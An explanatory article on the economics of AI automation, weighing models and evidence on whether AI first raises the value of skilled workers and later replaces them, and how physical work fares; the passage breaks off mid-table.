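# Will AI help skilled workers before it replaces them? The order of automation across skilled and physical work

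## Complements, substitutes and the tasks that make up a job

Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise the demand for human work by doing part of a job cheaply, so that the person doing the rest gets more done and employers want more such people. It can also lower demand by doing so much of the job that employers need fewer of them. Some economists argue that AI will first raise the value of skilled workers such as programmers, lawyers and analysts, then replace them once little remains that only they can do. A related claim is that physical work requiring little training will go to robots later than office work goes to AI, but more evenly, because a robot able to do one such job can do many.

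People deciding what to train for must rely mostly on evidence about the present. If AI is raising demand for a skilled group today, they can infer little about demand for that group in ten years without knowing which parts of the job machines have already taken over and which remain.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A task is a piece of work that either a person or a machine can do, such as reconciling a bank statement, setting up a ventilator or cashing a cheque for a casino customer. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes American occupations this way. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a much-cited study of which jobs AI might affect, used a version of the database that listed 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations.

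The tasks bundled into a job are hard to separate. Autor and Thompson (2025) point out in *Expertise* that most professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows why each expense arose. So when software takes over one task in a bundle, the worker often keeps the job and spends the freed hours on the remaining tasks. Whether the worker gains depends on what those tasks are.

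An input is a complement to a worker if the worker's labour becomes more valuable as the input gets cheaper or better. It is a substitute if demand for that labour falls instead. Whether an input is a complement or a substitute depends on the worker, and the same input can be both at once.

Suppose an insurance office has two employees. Anna handles disputed claims. Each claim takes her two hours of arguing with garages and policyholders and two hours of writing a report, so she closes ten in a forty-hour week. Ben's whole job is writing reports on undisputed claims. The office then buys software that writes reports. Anna now closes twenty claims a week, and an hour of her time is worth about twice as much to the office as before. Ben has no work left. The software does the same task for both of them, but only Anna has another task to spend the saved time on.

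Anna's position is less safe than it looks. If only ten disputed claims arrive each week, the office now needs only half of her time, so her gain depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. And if next year's version of the software can also handle disputes with garages, she will be in Ben's current position, which she could not have predicted from how busy she was this year.

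### The productivity effect and the displacement effect

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned this into a general account of automation in a series of papers from 2018 onwards. They distinguish the displacement effect, which is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over people's tasks, from the productivity effect, which is the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and output grows, because producing more requires more of the tasks that people still do. Whether automation raises or lowers demand for labour overall depends on which effect is larger, as the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) explains in its summary, *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. The summary adds a reinstatement effect, in which new technology also creates new jobs for people.

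The two main effects fit into one line of accounting. Total pay equals output multiplied by labour's share of it, so for small changes:

percentage change in total pay ≈ percentage change in output + percentage change in labour's share

Automation makes the first term positive (the productivity effect) and the second negative (the displacement effect).

The balance can shift as automation spreads, even if the machines are equally good at every step. Suppose spending is divided equally among tasks, so that labour's share is the share of tasks people still do. Automating a tenth of all tasks when people do 90 percent of them lowers labour's share from 90 to 80 percent. Output then has to grow by 12.5 percent to keep total pay the same, which is plausible if the machines are much cheaper than the workers. Automating another tenth of all tasks when people do only 20 percent of them halves labour's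 share, so output has to double to keep total pay the same.

Real cases are more complicated than this arithmetic. The savings may grow as machines improve, and new tasks may add to the human part of the bundle. Savings can also be small from the start. Acemoglu and Restrepo write of "so-so" technologies, machines only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, which displace workers and add little to output. Still, the arithmetic explains why rising demand today is weak evidence about later demand. Rising demand shows that the productivity effect is currently larger than the displacement effect, but not how much of the bundle people still do.

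### Job postings, employment, wages and labour's share

"Demand for workers" can refer to at least four different measures, and they often move separately.

Job postings are the vacancies that employers advertise, so they show intended hiring. They can fall sharply while employment, the number of people in work, hardly changes, because a firm that stops replacing workers who leave shrinks slowly. Employment therefore lags behind hiring decisions. Postings can also fall because fewer people quit.

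A Brookings review of recent research shows how much the choice of measure matters. One study found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Another, using payroll records, found that employment fell more in the most exposed occupations among young workers, but differed little by exposure among older ones. A third, using a government household survey, found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations. These results can all be true if firms stop hiring beginners. Postings and the number of young employees would then fall, but graduates who never get a first job in an occupation aren't counted among its unemployed.

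Wages can move against employment for decades. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over between 1980 and 2018:

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

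Their explanation is that computers took the easier part of the accounting clerk's job and the harder part of the inventory clerk's. Accounting clerks were left with problem-solving that fewer people could do, so their pay rose and their numbers fell. Inventory clerks were left largely with counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone could do, so more people entered the job and pay fell. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may plausibly have fallen for another reason: each clerk became so productive that fewer were needed to meet all the demand for their work. On either explanation, pay and headcount moved in opposite directions, so which group seems to have lost out depends on which measure is used.

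Automation can also lower pay without reducing the number of jobs. Satellite navigation and ride-hailing apps made the London taxi driver's memorised map of the city much less valuable. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, there are as many London cabbies as ever, but their earnings dropped by about 10 percent when Uber arrived. Average pay can also be misleading, because it goes up when a firm dismisses its lowest-paid staff, even if nobody has had a rise.

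Labour's share is the part of income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. In the standard account, automation always lowers labour's share, but workers can still earn more. If an industry's income grows from 100 to 150 and labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, total pay rises from 60 to 75. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that workers are earning less, and wages can hold steady while workers fall behind the owners.

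### Three things that "skilled" can mean

The National Academies consider it too simplistic to rank workers as low-, middle- or high-skilled, as economists often do, because a person can be highly skilled in carpentry and unskilled in software development. They prefer the term "expertise", meaning the know-how a particular objective requires, which earns a premium when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, and most controllers could work as crossing guards, but not vice versa. In 2021 the median controller earned $131,000 and the median crossing guard $31,500.

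The word "skilled" blurs three distinctions that matter for questions about AI. The most familiar is education, which is a poor guide to expertise in the trades because electricians and plumbers learn through long apprenticeships and seldom need a degree.

The effect of AI may also depend on seniority within an occupation. A first-year programmer and one with fifteen years' experience may have the same degree and job title but do mostly different work. If AI writes routine code, it may take over most of the beginner's tasks but only a small part of the veteran's.

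A third divide separates physical work, which requires the worker to be present, from work done on a screen. It cuts across the other two, since surgery and order picking are both physical. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) uses British data to rank workers by the AI exposure of their jobs, meaning the share of tasks that AI could affect, whether by helping or by replacing. Higher managerial, professional and technical workers are on average at the 69th percentile, and the group that includes clerical workers is at the 65th. Skilled trades, grouped with personal services and sales, are at the 29th, and the group containing machine operatives and elementary occupations is at the 14th. An electrician may have trained for far longer than an office clerk and still be much less exposed to this kind of AI.

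The claim that "AI will hurt the unskilled first" could be about school leavers, junior lawyers or warehouse pickers, and evidence about one group is weak evidence about the others.

### What exposure scores measure

Much of the research on AI and jobs relies on exposure scores, and the most widely used ones come from Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and an early version of the AI model GPT-4 rated tasks by whether access to a large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT) would cut the time they take by at least half with no loss of quality. A task had direct exposure if the model alone could do this, and indirect exposure if it would need extra software built around the model. Indirect exposure counts half as much in the main score. An occupation's score is an average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

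By this measure, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with more than half exposed. In the human ratings, the average occupation scored 0.14 on direct exposure alone, 0.30 on the main score, and 0.46 when indirect exposure, which depends on extra software, counted in full. Exposure also rose with the preparation a job requires, but dropped in the highest group. The share of workers in occupations scoring above one half was zero in jobs needing the least preparation, 34.5 percent in the second-highest of five groups, and 26.5 percent in the highest.

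Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish effects that augment labour from effects that displace it. The raters judged time savings, and the same saving can lead to either effect. If a task takes half as long, an employer can get twice as much work from the same staff or the same amount from half the staff. In the insurance office, report-writing would count as exposed for both Anna and Ben.

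Whether AI complements or replaces a worker also depends on the design of the tool. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine two AI systems for aircraft mechanics, who in the United States normally need specialised training and federal certification. One guides an untrained person through an inspection step by step, so the airline no longer needs the mechanic's expertise. The other extends what a trained mechanic can do by suggesting tests, checking the regulations and filling in the paperwork. A rater who asks only whether AI could halve the time an inspection takes might well answer yes for both systems.

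Data from job advertisements support the same conclusion. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used AI models to score 750 million Chinese job ads, once for exposure to language models and once for how far the work complements human ability. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.11, and handling customer complaints scored high on both. The AI raters agreed least on complementarity, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

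Which tasks AI takes over seems to matter at least as much as how many. The review *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries. Postings fell by 6.1 percent in highly exposed occupations overall, but only automation that lowered the expertise a job required predicted stagnant wages and job loss. The wage result agrees with Autor and Thompson, but they found that employment grew between 1980 and 2018 in occupations that lost their expert tasks. The new study covers a few years of postings and theirs covers four decades of headcounts, so the direction of the effect on employment remains uncertain.

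Several steps also separate exposure from a change in employment. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. A firm may leave an automatable task with a person because errors would be costly, or because the task is closely linked to supervision and coordination. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use of AI.

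The scores are less reliable than their decimals suggest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that when other researchers gave the Eloundou questions to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, the models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of task labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The paper's own index is more consistent, with correlations of about 0.87 to 0.90 between models at the task level, but it gives every position the score of its occupation, so a junior and a senior programmer get the same number. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) addresses the question of help or replacement more directly by scoring substitution and augmentation separately. Even so, a task that AI only assists with today may be one that the next model does alone.

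## The case that AI first helps skilled workers and later replaces them

Carriages made horses more useful, and cars later replaced them. The economist Robin Hanson uses this comparison in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from around 2000, to introduce the idea that computers could first raise the value of human labour and then replace it. He takes the comparison from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and that most people ought to welcome this.

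Demand for horses held up for decades before it collapsed. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war in 1910, after decades of rapid technical progress. By 1960 the US horse population had fallen by 85 percent. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses, so farmers had little warning of the decline. A 1915 sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The essay also reports that even in 1940 most farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

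Most economists doubt that the comparison with horses applies to people. Wassily Leontief made it in 1982, when US unemployment topped 10 percent, and unemployment has generally stayed far below that since. Unlike horses, people can also learn new jobs and own the machines that replace them. But Leontief's failed forecast doesn't show that machines will keep helping people forever. Judging whether they will requires knowing what would make them replace people instead.

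### Hanson's line of jobs

Hanson places every kind of job on a line from 0 to 1, though the mathematics works equally well for tasks. Either a person or a computer can do any job on the line. He orders the jobs by increasing human advantage, a, which is how many times more productive a person is than a computer at that job. Adding up columns of figures might be near 0, and calming a frightened patient near 1.

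Each job complements all the others. A good pilot, for example, is worth more to an airline whose computers never lose a booking. So a computer can replace one worker and help the rest, as with the report-writing software in the insurance office.

Employers give each job to a person or a computer, whichever does it more cheaply after allowing for productivity. Because people's advantage over computers rises along the line of jobs, there is a single border, b, with computers doing all the jobs below it and people doing all the jobs above it. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up.

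The wage then follows in three steps:

1. In Hanson's equation for output, equal stretches of the line earn equal income. A tenth of the line always earns a tenth of whatever income goes to jobs, whoever does them.
2. People hold a stretch of length 1 − b, so their total pay is proportional to Y(1 − b), where Y is the economy's output.
3. Competition gives every worker the same wage, so each earns that total divided by the size of the human workforce, H.

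wage ∝ Y(1 − b) / H

Suppose H never changes, and set the wage at 100 when people do everything. The figures are invented:

| Output (Y) | Border (b) | Part of the line that people hold | Wage index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 75% | 150 |
| 600 | 0.9 | 10% | 60 |

In the first step, output doubles and the human share of the line falls from 100 to 75 percent, so wages rise by half. In the second step, output triples, but the human share falls from 75 to 10 percent. Output would have had to grow 7.5-fold to keep wages level. Wages therefore fall, because the displacement effect now outweighs the productivity effect.

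Hanson's equations also give the wage as the human advantage at the border multiplied by the cost of using a computer. If people are 30 times as productive as a computer in the border job, and an hour of computer work costs $1, the wage has to be $30 an hour. If it were higher, employers would give the job to computers, and if it were lower, they would also hire people for jobs in which the human advantage is smaller. If the computer's cost falls to 10 cents while the border moves up to jobs in which people are 500 times as productive, the wage rises to $50. If the cost then falls to 1 cent, and people are nowhere more than 1,000 times as productive, the wage can be at most $10.

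Wages rise as long as human advantage at the border grows faster than computers get cheaper. How widely that advantage varies from job to job also affects how fast the border moves, which matters for the comparison with physical work. Hanson concludes that wages can climb for a long time and then fall steeply. He adds that if people keep a constant share of all capital, including the machines, income per person can rise quickly while wages shrink.

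### When the fall never comes

Hanson gives two conditions under which wages need not fall in the end. One is that people's advantage over computers has no upper limit and rises fast enough towards the top of the line of jobs. In the dollar example, if people were 10,000 times as productive as computers in the job at the border between human and computer work, that job would support a wage of $100 an hour even if computers cost 1 cent an hour.

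Economics can't settle whether some jobs will always be beyond machines. Korinek and Suh (2024) consider both possibilities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks people can). If human tasks can be endlessly complex, machines will never be able to do all of them. But the brain's computing capacity is finite, which suggests that the complexity of human tasks is too. In that case, machines would eventually be able to do every task.

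The other condition is that customers insist on people for some jobs, for instance because being served by a person carries status. If such jobs keep a constant share of spending, b stops short of 1 and wages eventually grow with output. If the border in the table stays at 0.9 for good, the fall in wages is long but temporary. The wage index is 60 when output is 600, returns to 100 when output reaches 1,000, and rises to 200 when output reaches 2,000.

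Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They also report that the protection might not last, because keeping human judges could become hard to defend if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, and people might one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* raises the possibility that even if the protection lasts, a few top entertainers might collect most of the money. The average wage would then hold up even though most workers earned little.

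### Intelligence work and physical work as separate sectors

Hanson assumes that computers advance along a single line, in the same way everywhere. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu instead divide the economy in two. They define intelligence tasks as those that people could do virtually, such as writing a report or software. All other tasks, including surgery and classroom teaching, count as physical.

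In the main version of Kording and Marinescu's model, the intelligence and physical sectors are complements, and more intelligence helps less and less if the physical sector stays the same. They call this intelligence saturation. Kording's example in Penn Today is a person restacking books on a table. A cleverer person might do it faster, but hands need a minimum amount of time to move the books.

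In their model, AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks, and the workers it displaces move to physical jobs. This affects wages in two ways. The scale effect pushes wages up, because AI raises intelligence output, which raises the output of the whole economy and makes physical workers more valuable. The reallocation effect pushes wages down, because more people compete to do physical work with the same buildings and equipment. Marinescu compares it to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

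With their baseline values, the two effects combine for small changes into one line:

percentage change in wages ≈ 1.67 × (percentage change in output − percentage change in the physical sector's share of workers)

Suppose the physical sector's share of workers rises by 10 percent, from 30 to 33 percent. If automation has meanwhile raised output by 12 percent, wages rise by about 3 percent. If it has raised output by only 8 percent, wages fall by about 3 percent.

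In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as automation spreads. *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, an article from Penn SP2 at Marinescu's university, puts the turning point at about a third of cognitive tasks. The paper shows the peak only on a chart, and its text includes neither that fraction nor the 37 percent that is sometimes quoted. Solving the paper's equations with its baseline values puts the peak at roughly 30 percent. Wages stay within one percent of their maximum when anywhere between 20 and 40 percent of cognitive tasks are automated, so it makes little sense to treat any exact figure as a threshold.

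By the same calculation, wages peak at about a third above their level with no automation. They then fall by about a fifth by the time intelligence tasks are fully automated, which leaves them slightly above where they started.

Kording and Marinescu take several of their values from earlier research, but they set two of them, the weight of the physical sector in the economy and the weight of equipment within that sector, to make wages rise and then fall. The baseline therefore shows that such a path is possible, but is not evidence that it is likely. If the physical sector's weight is 0.35 instead of 0.20, wages rise all the way to full automation. If the two sectors can replace each other more easily than in the baseline, wages end up far below where they started. Kording says in *Intelligence saturation*, a post about the paper, that the rise and fall is not a prediction.

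The baseline also holds the amount of AI constant. AI spreads to more tasks, but there is never any more of it. Kording and Marinescu drop this restriction in a second set of simulations, in which AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years:

| AI capital | The two sectors | Wages during automation | Wages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (baseline) | Complements | Rise, then fall | Not simulated |
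| Doubles every 6 months | Complements | Rise quickly | Level off |
| Doubles every 24 months | Complements | Rise more slowly | Level off |
| Doubles every 24 months | Substitutes | Rise, then fall | Grow slowly, without limit |

So the fall returns only if the doubling time is slower and customers can also replace physical goods and in-person services with virtual ones fairly easily. According to the paper, the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, so the growing-AI simulations look closer to present conditions than the baseline does. The fixed-AI case better fits a sudden burst of automation. But all these simulations assume that machines can't profitably replace people in physical work, and the results would look much worse for workers if robots could.

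Kording and Marinescu also propose a test. In their model, automation can lower wages only if the intelligence sector's share of employment falls. This follows from the equation above, because automation raises output, so wages can drop only if the physical sector's share of workers rises. Even then, wages may not fall, since a large enough gain in output can outweigh the shift.

They apply it to research by Hampole and colleagues, who found that firms not using AI grew more slowly, which reduced the employment share of less exposed occupations such as food preparation. According to the test, this means automation should have been raising wages. That is encouraging, but the test concerns the average worker in an economy where everyone can change jobs freely. Junior analysts could lose out while senior ones gain, with no change in the sector's total share. The share can also change for reasons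 unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population needing more nurses.

### Automation against investment

Korinek and Suh find a similar rise and fall using a different model. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines become able to do increasingly demanding ones. Their central variable is capital (machines, buildings and so on) per worker.

Each newly automated task spreads the existing capital over more tasks and crowds workers into fewer. At first this helps workers, because capital is plentiful and they are scarce. Eventually, so few tasks require humans that workers are no longer scarce. Some go back to doing automated tasks alongside machines, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns. In the model's units, this happens when 50 percent of tasks are automated if there is one unit of capital per worker, and at about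 91 percent if there are ten.

More capital therefore delays the fall in wages but makes it larger. In the example with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks. Once machines do around 83 percent, wages fall by about 85 percent.

Capital isn't fixed in reality, because automation makes investment more profitable. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race. Suppose there will always be some tasks that only people can do, but that their share shrinks by a constant percentage each year. With the paper's illustrative values, there are three outcomes:

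- If the share shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.
- If it shrinks by between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them because investment can't keep up.
- If it shrinks by more than 18 percent, wages collapse to what capital earns, and stay there.

With the same values, the economy can grow by 18 percent a year, far outside historical experience, so the order of the three outcomes is more credible than the percentages.

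Korinek and Suh also simulate different speeds of automation. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages roughly keep pace. If machines take over all human tasks within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

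Another simulation reverses the order of the horse story. AI automates a large group of tasks very quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to grow around the ninth year, when investment has caught up and labour is scarce again. In an extension of the model, replacement can come before help even within a single wave of automation. When AI can do a group of tasks but computing power is still short, each new data centre takes work from people and pushes wages down. Once machines have taken over the whole group, further investment raises wages again.

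Limited natural resources make matters worse for workers. In the slow scenario, where wages otherwise grow forever, Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of income. Wages then peak after about ten years because the fixed supply limits investment.

### What happens when machines can do everything

The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that economic theory alone doesn't establish that wages must collapse once machines can do all work more cheaply than people, though many people take this as obvious. Almost any model implies that full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce labour's share of it. Wages depend on output multiplied by labour's share, so they could rise or fall.

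In a numerical version of his simplest example, output is (√M + √1)², where M is the work that machines can do and human labour is set at 1. Machines can produce without people, but more of either still makes the other slightly more productive.

| Machine work (M) | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% |

Labour's share falls almost to zero, and wages rise fiftyfold. If machines and people are instead perfect substitutes, so that output is M + 1, where M is the number of machines, the wage stays at 1 however many machines there are. For wages to fall in this simple setting, Trammell has to add a source of crowding, such as a shortage of land. If output is √(M + 1), the wage falls from 0.5 with no machines to 0.05 with 99.

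Trammell argues that in an economy without such crowding, workers would be no worse off if a robot could do their work with a little electricity. The common intuition is that nobody would then pay a decent wage, because the electricity costs so little. But the electricity would become very valuable because it could now do a person's work, and its owners would get rich.

Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. Suppose capital can be used either as tools for people or as robots that work alone. If robots improve much faster than tools, investors will move capital into robots, people will have less equipment to work with, and wages will drop towards zero. Trammell therefore thinks the answer depends partly on which kinds of machine improve fastest.

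Trammell also disputes how low wages fall in Korinek and Suh's account. The final wage level depends on which features of today's economy the model holds constant as machines become perfect substitutes for workers. He writes that Korinek agreed, in discussion, that the paper's choice had no particular justification. Wages still rise and then fall in the model, but the objection undermines any claim about how poor workers would end up. In a joint paper, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages under full automation may rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

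Some models predict better outcomes for workers under partial automation. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), AI raises wages unless it can replace labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come from a period when machines could do far less of people's work, so they are a weak guide to what happens when machines can do most of it.

Trammell's argument applies to the whole economy, and he accepts that a single occupation is different. If cheap robots enter one occupation while the rest of the economy stays the same, each unit of that work becomes less valuable and the people doing it earn less. The intuition that cheap robots lower pay may therefore be right for programmers or lawyers, even if it is wrong for workers as a whole.

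### From an average wage to skilled workers

Hanson, Kording and Marinescu, and Korinek and Suh (in their main model) all describe one kind of worker earning one wage, so "wages rise and then fall" refers to that single wage. The claim that AI first helps skilled workers and later replaces them is about one group among several, and it needs assumptions that these models don't include.

Hanson's wage equation can be extended to show some of them. In this invented example, 60 percent of workers are in skilled office jobs and 40 percent are in physical jobs, and each group starts with the same proportion of all tasks. Machines take over only office tasks. The last two columns show what happens if nobody can change groups and if everybody can.

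| Output | Tasks left to office workers | Tasks left to physical workers | Wages, no movement between groups | Wage, free movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40% | Office 100, physical 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 40% | 40% | Office 133, physical 200 | 160 |
| 600 | 5% | 40% | Office 50, physical 600 | 270 |

The office workers are first helped and then replaced only if they can't move into physical work. If they can move freely, everyone's wage rises throughout, because displaced office workers share in the gains of physical work. The full claim therefore assumes that changing occupation is slow or costly, and that other people can't easily enter skilled work while it pays well.

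Another assumption is that machines take over the tasks in skilled jobs gradually. In the second row, the office workers' pay rose because output doubled while they lost only a third of their tasks. If they had lost more than half, their pay would have fallen immediately.

A group's gain also depends on demand for its work. In Hanson's equation, spending on each task automatically grows with the economy. Spending on a real occupation may not, as the example of the disputed insurance claims showed, so a group's gain can end early even if machines never become able to do the rest of its job.

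For AI to replace skilled workers later, machines must eventually do almost everything those workers now do, and new tasks must appear too slowly to make up for it. Hanson's model leaves out new kinds of jobs. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of very small existing tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system, for instance, consists of deciding what one wants, typing, and reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. If they are right, machines that have learned the small tasks could do many new jobs from the start. But if new work regularly requires something machines can't yet do, AI could help skilled workers for much longer before replacing them.

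When Korinek and Suh add workers of different skill to their model, they define skill as the most complex task a worker can do, and machines replace the least skilled first. Each worker's wage can rise until machines reach that worker's level, then drops to what capital earns, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. Skilled office workers would be replaced before warehouse workers only if what is hard for people is often easy for machines. There is some basis for this assumption, as Korinek and Suh note that walking over uneven ground takes a great deal of computation, though people find it effortless.

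Different groups may also gain and lose at the same time. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, group workers by their relation to AI instead of by skill. In their model, as AI improves, pay falls for workers it can replace, such as routine coders and translators. Pay keeps pace with the economy for workers AI helps but can't replace, such as doctors and teachers, and grows faster than the economy for those who build AI. Nobody changes category, so no group is helped first and replaced later. That would happen only if better AI moved workers from the helped group to the replaceable one, for example if it could do a software architect's work alone.

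Even a rise in skilled pay might have nothing to do with help from AI. Fortune (2024) reports on a study led by Costas Cavounidis of the University of Warwick, which found that pay can rise in an occupation that people expect to disappear. Newcomers stay away and some workers leave early, so employers have to pay more to keep the rest. The researchers call this premium an "obsolescence rent". Wages in a skilled occupation like this would rise before its workers were replaced, as the theory predicts, even if AI had never made them more productive.

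## The case that skilled workers stay needed

Economists who expect skilled workers to stay needed doubt that machines will soon do almost all of these workers' tasks, or that demand for the remaining tasks will soon disappear. Some focus on customers, who may buy much more of a service once it gets cheap. Others focus on how a job's tasks depend on each other and how much expertise the tasks left to people require.

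### Lower prices and more customers

Suppose a new tool lets every worker in an industry produce 1.5 times as much. If competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price falls by a third. The industry may then need more workers or fewer, depending on how much more customers buy. James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the result from the elasticity of demand. For a constant elasticity e, it takes three steps:

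1. Productivity rises by a factor g, so the price falls to 1/g of its old level.
2. Customers respond by buying g^e times as much.
3. Each worker now makes g times as much, so the industry needs g^e / g times as many workers.

change in employment = g^(e − 1)

If productivity rises by half (g = 1.5), employment grows by 22 percent when the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and shrinks by 18 percent when it is 0.5. If productivity triples, employment grows by 73 percent or shrinks by 42 percent. Faster progress therefore speeds up job growth when the elasticity is above one and job losses when it is below one. Bessen concludes in *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* that elasticity determines whether employment rises or falls, while the speed of progress determines only how quickly this happens.

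His evidence comes from American cotton, steel and cars. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired many more people. At the start of that century the average adult owned one set of clothes. By the middle of the twentieth, most people had full closets, and further price cuts no longer sold much more cloth. Broadwoven textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel went from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the same period. Trade explains part of the decline, especially since the 1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand. His rough estimates show how far elasticity fell:

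| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

To explain the fall, Bessen ranks the uses of a product by how much buyers value them. While the price is high, people pay only for the most valuable uses, and each price cut brings in many new ones. Once the price is low, few uses remain to bring in. He proves that several common distributions of value make demand turn from elastic to inelastic as the price falls. The exponential distribution gives an easy illustration, because the elasticity can be made equal to the price. In these invented figures, productivity doubles from each row to the next:

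| Productivity | Price and elasticity | Quantity sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 739 | 369 |
| 4 | 1 | 2,009 | 502 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 3,312 | 414 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4,252 | 266 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 4,818 | 151 |

Employment grows fivefold and then falls by 70 percent, although the technology improves at the same pace throughout and never takes over a whole job. So Bessen's history is a case of machines first helping a group of workers and later putting them out of work. Employment starts to fall when customers have most of what they want, however much of the work still needs people. So skilled workers can't judge from machine ability alone how long employment will keep growing. Software developers are a current example. In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) considers demand for software still elastic but warns that it could be satisfied one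 day, as demand for cloth was.

The formula also depends on savings reaching customers in full. If wages make up only half of an industry's costs and the other costs per unit stay the same, a 1.5-fold rise in productivity lowers the price by a sixth instead of a third. Employment then falls by 12 percent, even with an elasticity of 1.5. For automation to create jobs in many skilled services, demand would need to be more elastic than the simple formula suggests.

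A more serious objection is that the formula assumes every unit of output still takes some human work. Bessen accepts that once machines replace people completely, demand for the product no longer creates demand for workers. But of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, lift operators, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He limited his argument to ten or twenty years, because after that markets might be saturated and AI might be able to replace many more occupations. He was also writing when AI could do much less office work than it can now.

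Growth in an industry can also hide losses among its most skilled workers. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson note that factories rapidly wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters after 1815. Those artisans had spent decades mastering their trades, and the factory jobs that replaced their work were simple and gruelling. Because demand for cloth was elastic, there was still plenty of work in textiles, but much of it went to other people with different skills.

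### Jobs that are only as good as their weakest part

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI did 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans explains when that might be good for workers. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend the time on strategy, which improves the whole service. But automation may instead leave less legal work to do, so that fewer lawyers are needed.

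The hopeful version draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. Someone who gets each of ten tasks right 95 percent of the time gets all ten right only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per task, the figure is about 90 percent.

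*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker with a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, that improvement raises the value of the rest of the job. Alex Imas calls this the focus effect in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

In a hypothetical job, a worker has ten hours to do ten tasks. The quality of a task done by hand is the number of hours spent on it raised to the power of 0.2, so each extra hour helps less than the last. A machine does any task at quality 1, which is what the worker achieves in one hour. Output is the product of the ten qualities.

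| Tasks the machine does | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
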